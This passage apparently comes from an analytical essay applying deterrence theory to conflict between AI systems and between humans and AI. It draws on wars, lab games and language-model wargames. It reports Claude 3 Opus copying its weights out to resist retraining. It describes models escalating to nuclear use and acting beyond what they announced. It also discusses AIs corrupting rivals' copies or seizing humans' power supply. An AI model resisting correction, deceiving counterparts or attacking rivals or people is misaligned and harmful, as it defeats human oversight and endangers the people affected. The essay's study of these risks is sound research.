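Salib and Goldstein's numbers illustrate how much depends on the third step. They value peace at 3,000 for each side and a mutual all-out attack at 1,000. Suppose that a side gains another 100 by stealing some of its rival's computing time, and that the theft leads to all-out war with probability r. Stealing is better than leaving the rival alone only if (1 − r) × 3,100 + r × 1,000 is more than 3,000, which means r must be below about 4.8 percent.

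Kroenig and Trager derive the paradox from a game in which two states may start a conventional war and then decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If either state would gain from a nuclear first strike once the fighting began, both expect any war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one. An insecure second strike on one side is therefore enough to prevent conventional war. If both second strikes become secure, a dissatisfied state can start a conventional war without expecting it to turn nuclear.

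### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling doubted that anyone could be sure a small war would stay small. He observed that a threat normally has to be a commitment to act, because someone who says only that he may act admits that he may not. But a threat that he may act can be believable if he does not fully control the final decision. Once a limited war has begun, a false alarm, a panic or a misreading of the other side's intentions could lead to a much larger one. A government can therefore threaten its opponent with a risk of all-out war even if it would never choose such a war. Schelling called this *the threat that leaves something to chance*.

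On this view, American troops in Europe were like a series of trip wires. Each had some chance of setting off a nuclear war, so the danger grew as an invader advanced. Threatening a risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war. A government that threatens certain war has to fight or back down if its opponent can't stop in time. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, it can carry out the threat and will probably avoid war, though avoiding war once doesn't prove that the risk was small.

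Johnson calls the two views the *red-line model* and the *brinkmanship model*. In the red-line model, small attacks carry a negligible risk of all-out war. In the brinkmanship model, nobody can remove that risk.

The risk of war may restrain both sides, but not always enough. If each theft in the example has a 2 percent chance of starting a war, each is still worth committing. But if both sides steal ten times, their gains cancel out, and there is a 33 percent chance that one of the 20 thefts starts a war. Each side then expects about 2,300 instead of 3,000.

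The side that cares more about a dispute can also use risk to put pressure on the other, which may give way first. Johnson quotes Jervis, who thought better brakes wouldn't make a game of chicken safer because the drivers would just go faster to frighten each other as much as before.

### The nuclear evidence

The most discussed case is the war between India and Pakistan at Kargil, in the disputed territory of Kashmir. In early 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005), they took a strip of land 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. India had answered an attack on Kashmir in 1965 by widening the war to other parts of the border, but in 1999 it kept to its own side of the line, and the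 Pakistanis eventually withdrew.

Krepon reports that an Indian government review blamed Pakistan for exploiting the room for conflict below the threshold of a major war. Most scholars of the region read the war this way, as an example of Snyder's paradox, but Kapur argues that they have the mechanism backwards. India's conventional forces were much stronger than Pakistan's, so if nuclear escalation had been very unlikely, India could have crushed the incursion with a full-scale conventional attack. Pakistan could risk provoking India only because such an attack might have led to nuclear war. A Pakistani official told Kapur that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand" and that this had deterred India.

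Kapur's account fits Schelling's theory better than Snyder's, but it also shows that a shared risk can protect an aggressor. However, the account depends heavily on what leaders later said about their motives. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out in *No paradox here?* that Benazir Bhutto, whom Kapur quotes on Pakistan's reasoning, was not in power during the Kargil war. They also note that India's army chief at the time attributed his country's restraint mainly to concern for world opinion.

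Statistical studies have also produced conflicting results. Kroenig and Trager, in a 2015 draft, examined pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. They found that a dispute was more than ten times as likely in a stable pair as in an unstable one, a 950 percent increase. But there were only 46 disputes, and these included threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

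Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, also found support for the paradox. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. In Bell and Miller's (2015) data, however, pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely than other pairs to fight wars or engage in low-level conflict, according to E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*.

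Bailo and Goldsmith think it is misleading to compare nuclear pairs of states with all other pairs, because most pairs, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, have no quarrel and no prospect of getting nuclear weapons. They instead estimated how much conflict three nuclear pairs would have had without nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, they used a weighted average of other rival pairs, mainly Egypt–Israel and Greece–Turkey, that matched India and Pakistan's record before 1990.

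| Pair | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | about the same |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | lower, but with only four years of data |

The paradox therefore fits one of the three cases, and that case is why people believed in it after the Cold War. The evidence supports treating the paradox as a real possibility, but not as a regular pattern.

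Cyberattacks are closer to what AI systems might do to each other. A study in Small Wars Journal found statistical support for extending the stability-instability paradox to cyber conflict between states, though governments could lose much more than their computers in such a conflict.

Johnson's article is about states that use AI in war, not AI systems as parties. He had no real war of this kind to study, so he wrote two fictional ones over Taiwan. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel in a collision. Each side's AI adviser then interprets the other side's precautions as preparations to attack, and 85 minutes after the collision the American adviser recommends a limited nuclear strike. In the second, an American bomber raids a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The base houses nuclear submarines, so Beijing thinks the raid is an attempt to destroy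 its means of retaliation. It strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear weapon off Hawaii.

Johnson offers the stories as illustrations, not predictions, but he also concludes that they support the brinkmanship model. They can't support it, because he chose how they end. They are more useful for showing how a limited attack might be misread.

### Small attacks between AI systems

A *limited attack* between AI systems is one that harms a rival without aiming to stop it for good. A system might quietly steal a rival's computing time, tamper with data the rival relies on, corrupt a few of the rival's copies, or slow its work by overloading a service it needs.

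The first two steps of the paradox are less certain for AI systems than they were for the superpowers. An AI system may be bad at retaliating after an all-out attack, and if it hides its reserve, its rival may not know how well it could retaliate. On Kroenig and Trager's reasoning, this should discourage small attacks, since any of them might lead to an all-out one. But the two systems would then be holding back only because they were already close to war.

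Schelling's restraint is weaker too, because it relies on fights that both sides can see, and a victim can't overreact to a theft it never notices. If the victim notices only one theft in ten, the thief in the example still gains by stealing even if each discovery has a 47 percent chance of starting an all-out war. Secrecy can also make thefts more dangerous later. One stolen hour of computing looks like a nuisance, but a victim that discovers a thousand such thefts at once may conclude that its rival is preparing to destroy it.

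An AI system might be able to make Schelling's kind of threat more precisely than a government can. Schelling pointed out that a government can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. An AI system could run a program that answers each theft it detects with a 5 percent chance of all-out attack, and let its rival inspect the program. If the system detected every theft, a 5 percent chance would be just enough to deter a theft worth 100. If it detected one in ten, the chance would have to be about 48 percent. The rival would also have to believe that the system would obey the program when the random draw resulted in war, although by then the system would be much better off ignoring it.

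### Where a limit could lie

Small attacks are more likely to stay small if both sides recognise the same limits. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly, whom Kapur quotes, thinks that nuclear weapons encourage minor wars as long as neither side breaches certain "shared thresholds". The two obvious thresholds at Kargil were the Line of Control, which India did not cross, and any use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein's worry about missing landmarks applies less to two AI systems, but the limits they would both recognise are hard to observe or enforce.

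A limit on the amount of harm would have no natural stopping point. A system that tolerates losing 1 percent of its computing time has no obvious reason to go to war over 2 percent. A ban on altering the other side's copies would be clearer, because "none" is a more obvious limit than "no more than five." But the victim might not notice a violation.

The most useful limit would forbid attacks on either side's reserve. But a rival must know where the reserve is to respect that limit, and a system that reveals the location makes its reserve easier to destroy.

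The victim may also be unable to tell a limited attack from the start of an all-out one. An intruder that breaks into a computer to steal processing time can often delete what it finds there too, and the victim sees only the break-in. As with the submarine base in Johnson's story, the danger is greatest when the target serves two purposes. A system that keeps its reserve on the same computers as its everyday copies has reason to treat every theft as an attempt to disarm it.

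### When small attacks add up

Suppose an AI system has 100 reserve copies and needs five of them to survive an all-out attack that destroys each with probability 0.9. Even if enough survive, it has a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the other five hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. Its rival corrupts some of the copies before attacking:

| Sound copies left | Chance that at least five survive | Overall chance of retaliating |
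|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 58% |
| 80 | 91% | 54% |
| 60 | 73% | 43% |
| 40 | 37% | 22% |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a system gains from an all-out attack once the chance of ruinous retaliation falls below 40 percent. If a rival's small attack destroys 20 of a system's copies, that chance falls by only 4 percentage points, so starting a war over them would make no sense. Losing another 20 lowers it by 11 points, and the system can still deter its rival. Losing 20 more lowers it by 21 points, and the rival can now gain from an all-out attack. A system that tolerates each small attack to avoid a war can therefore lose the threat that was preventing one.

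If the victim notices what is happening, it has a reason to attack while it still can, and its rival has a reason to expect this. In a passage Johnson quotes, Snyder warned that events such as losing a limited war could make it much worse not to strike first. Small attacks that begin because all-out war seems impossible may therefore end up making all-out war attractive.

If the victim doesn't notice that some of its copies have been corrupted, there may be no crisis. It still believes it has 100 sound copies, while its rival knows that only 40 are sound and can attack without warning. Corrupting a copy is better for the attacker than deleting it, because a missing copy might raise an alarm.

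An AI system can quickly replace lost copies from intact ones, whereas a country can't quickly replace lost submarines. If the system notices its losses early, small attacks on its copies achieve little. The rival would gain more by attacking things that copying can't replace, such as the computers the reserve needs, or by altering the stored file the system copies itself from. Every replacement would then have the goals the rival chose.

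## Evidence from past wars, experiments and simulated crises

Preemptive wars are rare, which suggests that fear of being attacked does not often lead to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the dozens of wars between states since 1815: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967.

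Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, thinks only the Israeli attack was clearly right of these three. The closure of the Strait of Tiran and the rhetoric of the time were about as strong as evidence of a coming attack gets, and Israel couldn't keep its reservists mobilised for long without risking economic collapse. China feared that American troops would move against it once they reached the Yalu River, on its border with Korea, but Betts is almost certain they would not have. In 1914 the great powers' war plans depended on mobilising quickly and attacking, so once one mobilised, the others felt they had to follow.

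### Why so few, and whether it would be the same for AI

Betts's explanation is that governments can rarely be sure whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or only a response to rising tension. That is surely part of the reason, but under the theory a side can have reason to attack without being sure. A side with a critical risk of 10 percent should attack if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival will. So the leaders who held back either had much higher critical risks than that or waited when the formula implied they should attack.

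Both explanations are plausible. Before nuclear weapons, no state could destroy another within hours, so being struck first was usually not much worse than fighting from the start. That makes the critical risk, the probability of attack above which striking first is the better choice, high. Leaders may also dread starting a war that might not have happened otherwise, or have ministers and allies who argue with them.

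Neither explanation is very reassuring about AI systems. If states held back because a surprise attack wouldn't have finished them, their record is weak evidence of how a system would behave if a rival could delete it within minutes. If they held back out of reluctance, an AI system might not share it, and might simply compare its estimate with its critical risk and act on the result.

The count also leaves out crises that nearly went wrong. Betts mentions the Cuban missile crisis, when American nuclear bombers and missiles were on hair-trigger alert. He also notes that Cold War strategists' main concern was avoiding conditions that could lead to mistaken preemption. Preemptive wars may be rare partly because people worked hard to prevent them.

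Still, Reiter's finding weakens the case that mutual fear is enough to start a war. Many pairs of armed, hostile states have feared each other for decades without either attacking.

Preventive wars look much more common, though mainly because most governments that attack without immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse. Betts can't find one that was clearly a good idea. In the early 1950s some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, but within a few years Stalin was dead. Others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s China was a tacit ally. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Betts thinks it is hard to tell whether the strike slowed Iraq's weapons programme or spurred it on.

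An AI system that expects a rival to overtake it would face the same uncertainty. The rival's developer might retrain it, replace it or run out of money first. A system that took this into account would have less reason to attack early than Fearon's model implies, since the model treats the shift in power as certain.

Historical evidence only modestly supports Jervis's claim that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found the evidence decidedly mixed.

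### Two strangers and a button

Laboratory games with students and small sums of money let researchers vary whether a player can attack, which historians can't do with the crisis of 1914. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) used a game in which two people who never meet each receive 1,500 yen. Each has 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button on a computer screen. If neither does, both keep their money. If one presses first, that player pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

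Pressing the button never earns anyone money, so a player who wants only money would press it only out of fear. A spiteful player might press it to end up ahead of the other. To separate the two motives, the experimenters ran a second version in which only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear. One person in 26 pressed it in that version, compared with almost half when both buttons worked.

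This is the best direct evidence that fear of attack causes attacks. The payoffs also allow a comparison with the theory. Peace is worth 1,500, First 1,400 and Struck 500. If both players press, the faster one wins, so Both is worth an average of 950 to equally quick players. The critical risk is 100 ÷ (100 + 450), or about 18 percent.

The one-sided version gives a rough estimate of the basic risk, one in 26 or about 4 percent, though with so few people the true figure could be several times higher. In Schelling's model, neither player would have had a reason to attack out of fear if both had known that number. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition, which allows for small differences in what each side has seen, requires a critical risk above 50 percent for peace, so it predicts that everyone attacks. The players' behavior fell between the two predictions.

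A replication with 176 students in Japan, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), made the attack less damaging:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen |
| What the victim loses | 1,000 yen | 500 yen |
| Critical risk | 18% | 33% |
| Players who attacked | almost half | 19% |

The fall in attacks fits the formula, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In particular, the replication sorted players into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The fairer comparison is therefore with a version the original team ran with groups at the original stakes, in which about 30 percent attacked. In both experiments, it made no significant difference whether the other player belonged to the same group.

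Attacking at the original stakes seems to have been reasonable. When 30 percent of players attack, pressing the button earns about 1,265 yen on average and waiting earns 1,200. Attackers were right to fear the other players, who were also afraid. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* nevertheless describes the attackers as having no reasonable expectation that the other player would want to attack. In the replication, waiting was the better choice, at about 904 yen against 861, and most people waited.

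Players in identical positions also behaved very differently in the replication, where 30 percent of the men attacked but only 5 percent of the women did. A player facing an anonymous stranger can't tell how likely the stranger is to attack, and an AI system would have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar rival.

Groups may behave similarly. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk conclude from a laboratory experiment that defensive intentions motivate preemptive attacks between groups. But in a group version of the button game in Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), people who faced a possible attack reported intense fear, yet their preemptive behaviour didn't change.

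### Adding time, weapons and trade

Nearly everyone who attacks in the button game does so within the first second, whereas real rivals have time to build trust or lose their nerve. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes an experiment in which two players earned money over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could no longer strike back. Players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it in others, and up to 80 percent struck. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

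Neither game lets the victim retaliate. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added retaliation. In it, 228 Australian students played in pairs for 13 rounds, and each could buy one "rocket" per round for a dollar. The instructions called the rockets tokens, to avoid suggesting a war. A strike ruined whichever player had fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. Striking cost 1.50 dollars and earned nothing, so players who cared only about money, and knew that their rivals did too, should never have struck or bought a rocket.

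| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Half a rocket ahead, and the players can trade | 26 | 27% |

When rockets were visible, peace depended on the two players having equal numbers of them. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, so they stayed level, and never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Nine of the players who got ahead struck at once, and four struck later.

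Hiding the rockets prevented most of the violence. Sixteen pairs had unequal arsenals at some point, but none of those players knew it and none struck. The only three strikes came from players who had as many rockets as their rivals, so they ruined both sides, and one of those players later called their strike a mistake. This somewhat supports the idea that an AI system can deter rivals by hiding the size of its reserve. However, the rules guaranteed that a player who struck with fewer rockets than their rival would be ruined. An AI system that misjudged a rival's hidden reserve might lose only the element of surprise.

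In the third version, 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A lead of half a rocket disappears if the rival buys one and the leader doesn't, so the leader has to keep spending or strike now. A lead of one and a half is safe for at least another round. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model also implies that a modest lead can be worse than a large one. But the peaceful pairs may have been more trusting to begin with, in which case the gap didn't cause the peace.

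In the last version, the players also bargained over 7 dollars every round and nearly always split the money evenly. A player who struck gave up all future bargains, which raised the value of peace relative to a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to have this effect between humans and AI.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a later experiment in which one side knew it was about to become weaker, as in Fearon's model. The rising side made an offer, and the declining side accepted it or fought. Then the odds of winning shifted and they bargained again. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit to a promise, as Fearon's argument predicts. Talking beforehand and playing repeatedly also reduced them.

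The experiments are good evidence that fear can cause attacks between people who have no quarrel, and that the payoffs affect how often it does. They can't show how often this happens when the stakes are serious, because the players risked only small sums, such as ten dollars, and weren't responsible for anyone else. None of the strike games let a player profit from attacking, so they don't test the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein expect.

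### Language models as rival leaders

AI systems might be calmer or more ruthless in a crisis than the students in laboratory experiments, and researchers have begun to test their behavior with wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and human national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the humans, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario described the situation.

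In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) objects that such studies usually test a single decision, so they can't show how a reputation forms. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

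On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words, not numbers. Once a side chose nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make its move more extreme than it intended, and only that side would know it was an accident.

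| Model | Games in which it used a nuclear weapon | Games in which it reached a threat against cities or beyond | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to accidents that pushed a slightly less extreme choice to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

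Nuclear threats did little to restrain the opponent. It de-escalated a quarter of the time after a move at any nuclear level. After the use of a nuclear weapon, it de-escalated in 18 percent of cases by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another.

The rules of the game explain some of these high rates. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Territory was zero-sum, so apart from avoiding a simultaneous all-out attack, there was no peaceful outcome that both sides preferred to the current fight. In Schelling's terms, neither side had a Peace payoff worth protecting. A model trying to win had a reason to escalate whether or not it was afraid, so the high rates don't show that fear caused the escalation.

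This objection doesn't undermine the comparison between models, because all three played by the same rules. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, and it used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of all its open-ended games. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. In one contest over mineral deposits, the side holding more territory at the end would take everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that it would certainly lose otherwise, so it used one and won.

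Payne suspects that OpenAI's training to avoid harmful answers made GPT-5.2 restrained until restraint meant certain defeat, but he can't confirm this from outside the company. The model's restraint misled its opponents. In one game, it mostly did what it announced, or less, for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. An AI system that uses a rival's past behaviour to estimate the risk it poses could make the same mistake if the rival has never been close to losing.

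A known last turn keeps the peace in Schelling's game of alternating turns, but Payne's deadlines encouraged attacks. Payne's last turn decided a winner-takes-all contest, so the side that was behind had a strong reason to attack on it. Opponents who had grown used to that side's restraint didn't expect the attack.

### How the models reasoned about surprise

In one of the seven scenarios, about a surprise attack, both leaders received a prompt stating that their opponent was preparing a massive first strike, that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and that failing to act would mean certain destruction. A leader who believes all of this should attack, because the near-certain probability of being attacked exceeds almost any critical risk. The scenario therefore tests whether models question a threat described in their prompt, and can't show that they would come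 to fear an attack on their own.

In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini ordered all-out war by the fourth turn because it judged that its chance to strike first was closing. GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while doing less than it announced, and Gemini took this as cover for GPT-5.2's last preparations. A human might as easily have concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and Gemini mistakenly drew that conclusion in another game.

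Claude opened the scenario with the most accommodating move any model ever made. Its background briefing rated the intelligence about the opponent as moderate, with significant gaps, and Claude reasoned that acting on flawed reports could cause the exchange it was trying to avoid. By the fourth turn it had described Schelling's problem almost exactly, reasoning that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for the start of a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate.

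But understanding the problem didn't make Claude peaceful. After Gemini, its opponent in that game, also de-escalated, Claude gradually out-escalated it and won. Elsewhere, Claude kept its word 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but once it was using nuclear options, most of its moves went beyond what it had announced. A rival that knew this would have little reason to believe Claude's reassurances in a crisis, when they would matter most.

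The games in which a model played itself offer some evidence on whether identical systems would understand and trust each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. Two copies of Claude, both rated highly credible, had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Each correctly predicted that the other would escalate, and escalated in response. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each model played itself only once, and the copies had opposing instructions, which made them separate parties, but the results suggest that sharing a model isn't enough to prevent escalation.

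The models forecast their opponents' actions well on average but poorly when it mattered most. Claude's forecasts came within 85 points on average, on a scale that ran up to 1,000, and didn't consistently over- or underestimate its opponents. But between 6 and 11 percent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, enough to miss a jump from conventional war to a nuclear demonstration. A cautious system might assume the worst in response, which would protect it against surprise but make it more dangerous to its rival.

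Payne also reports an earlier experiment, without nuclear weapons, that he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. Models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a changing population of opponents and made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited opponents who cooperated and punished those who didn't. OpenAI's kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. The models behaved similarly in the nuclear games, which suggests that some of these differences come from the models and not just from the Cold War setting.

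Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. He gave his leaders personalities, one cautious and one unpredictable, and told them that allies or rivals would punish weakness. No human players took part, so there is no way to tell whether people would have been calmer under the same rules.

A better test of the theory would have models play both versions of the button game. If they pressed the button only when the other side could press it too, the cause would be fear. If they pressed it just as often when the other side could not, the cause would be something worse than fear, and reassurance would not help.

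### Whether a system would protect its goals

Payne's models fought for goals that a prompt gave them, and those goals lasted only until the game ended. The argument that real AI systems might attack each other assumes that a system has lasting goals and would act to protect them. The evidence for this assumption comes from studies of how models interact with their own developers.

In the study of Claude 3 Opus already mentioned, the model often tried to copy its weights out before a retraining it objected to, but it did so in a scenario the researchers had built. The study is evidence that a model can resist a threat to its values, but not that models would do so without such a scenario.

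A system that cared what its successors wanted would have more to lose if a rival retrained it, so its critical risk would be lower than that of a system that didn't care.

However, Claude 3 Opus acted in only some of the trials. Some copies of a system might therefore treat retraining as an attack while others didn't, so a rival couldn't be sure which response to expect.

An AI system that protects the goals its developers gave it will resist a competitor's attempt to change them. The competitor may be unable to tell whether that resistance will stop at self-defence, so it could reasonably raise its estimate of the basic risk, even if the system's goals were exactly what its developers intended.

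## Measures that could make a first strike less attractive

A side can sometimes make itself safer by protecting its rival. In an example from Schelling, two business partners each suspect the other of planning to run off with their joint assets. One of them may do well to buy the other a padlock, because a partner with less to fear has less reason to run first. Similarly, a side that visibly gives up its ability to surprise its rival makes itself safer by giving the rival less reason to strike first.

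Suppose systems A and B play a trust game where Peace is worth 3,000 to each, First 2,500, Both 1,000 and Struck 0. Each has a critical risk of one third. Under Chassang and Padro i Miquel's rule, peace survives small differences in what each side has seen only if the two critical risks add up to more than 1. Here they add up to two thirds, so it doesn't. Now suppose A helps B protect its reserve copies. B's Struck rises to 800, and A's First falls to 1,500 because B could hit back. B's critical risk rises to 71 percent and A's to 60 percent, so peace survives, even though B has done nothing for A. If the alternative is a mutual attack, A should be willing to give up as much as 2,000 to provide this help.

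One AI system, A, could make a first strike less attractive by warning its rival, B, about a flaw in B's software. B would be foolish to install a repair written by A, since it might contain a new way in, but B can test a description of the flaw and write its own repair. But if A uses the same software, it has to fix its own copy first, or B could use the flaw against it. The warning also reveals that A has been studying B's defences, and B can't tell how many other flaws A has found and not disclosed.

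Other measures also change a payoff or an estimate of risk, and their effect depends on which one they change. In the trust game above, adding 500 to Peace, adding 500 to Struck or taking 500 off First would each raise the critical risk from one third to one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, keeping the peace requires a higher Peace or a lower First, so raising Struck alone isn't enough.

### Making peace worth more

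Salib and Goldstein, writing about conflict between humans and AI, propose raising Peace by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They argue that a contract not to attack would be useless, because the loser of a war couldn't sue and there might be no court left. Ordinary contracts, such as one for an AI system to design a vaccine in return for computing time, are small enough for courts to enforce. Without a court, each exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, since a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying. Property rights stop others from confiscating what the system earns, and the right to sue stops them from threatening to destroy it to get good terms.

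In one example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends all trade. Trading is therefore worth more than attacking if it lasts at least 1,667 exchanges.

This calculation gives distant exchanges the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only of very patient systems. If trade has a fixed chance of ending before each new exchange, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 1 in 1,667. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon might therefore still attack. If each exchange were worth 300, the total would reach 5,000 even with a 6 percent chance of trade ending. The model also leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets from being left alone. If that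 continues alongside trade, trade has to add only 2,000.

Another objection is that humans may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in billable time, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI system that was short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But this depends on what the system is short of. Humans can live without AI chips but not without energy, so a system short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

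Trade could also make a system rich enough to stop needing its partners. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair AI systems' rights with duties, such as not buying weapons and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much a breach helped the system gain power, since a breach might do no immediate harm. They would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

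There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from conflicts in which neither side could quickly and permanently eliminate the other, as one AI system might be able to do.

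Two similar AI systems would probably gain less from trade than humans and AI would, but a contract not to attack might work between them, although Salib and Goldstein consider such a contract unenforceable between humans and AI. Neutral human courts would still exist after one system had deleted the other, so the victim's owner could sue, and the court could order the seizure of the winner's computers. The contract could work only for as long as humans could overpower the winner.

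### Making defeat less final

Schelling warned that an enemy without some tolerable way out will react like a trapped lion. An AI system that expects deletion whatever it does has no such way out. A guarantee that nobody will delete it would make being struck first less bad for it, so it would have less reason to attack out of fear.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right against deletion would be enough on its own. In their model, the right raises an AI's payoff from submitting to humans from 0 to 1,500, so the AI prefers submitting to a mutual attack, which is worth 1,000 to it. Humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000, which is still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999 to humans, the arrangement would fail, because they would have to give up at least 1,000 to satisfy the AI, leaving them with less than 3,000. The guarantee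 is also hard to believe, because keeping it is against humans' interests, and they would have more reason to break it if they saw the AI growing stronger.

These objections apply to relying on the guarantee in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, where the motive for striking first is fear, even a modest improvement in the Struck payoff could make a first strike less attractive.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so retirement would no longer mean permanent erasure. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express.

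Storage alone would do little to satisfy a system that is considering an attack because it wants to get something done. A file on a disk is worth almost nothing to such a system unless someone runs it again. Suppose the system would return to a position worth 3,000 if it were revived. In the trust game, a 10 percent chance of revival makes Struck worth 300 and raises the critical risk from 33 to 42 percent. Raising the critical risk to 50 percent requires about a one in six chance of revival. Storage alone would do more for a system that valued its own preservation for its own sake, but nothing for a system that feared only what its replacement would do in the meantime.

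A developer's promise also doesn't bind a rival AI system, which could delete the archive along with the running copies. A neutral archive would offer more protection, because humans could use it to restore any victim of an attack. This would raise Struck and lower First. But the archive would be a tempting target, because a thief could search the stored weights for weaknesses and an intruder could alter them. Storing a short digital fingerprint of each file elsewhere would let humans detect alteration but not theft.

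### Making a first strike pay less

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it won't attack them if advanced AI is about to make it overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest argue that spending money up front to show good intentions proves little. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the money just as readily and attack later. A penalty that falls only on an attacker is more useful because it changes what the state will want to do once it is strong. In their basic model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from attacking.

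With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, that gain is 2,000. But a penalty that seems large now may seem trivial later to a state or an AI system that has become far richer.

One way to arrange the penalty is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps or destroys it if the owner attacks. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in another country and keep using them remotely. To avoid the penalty, an attacker would have to strike its rival and the escrow holder at the same time. Many AI systems already run on other people's computers, so their hosts could act as escrow holders. But the host would have to notice the attack and respond before the system moved elsewhere.

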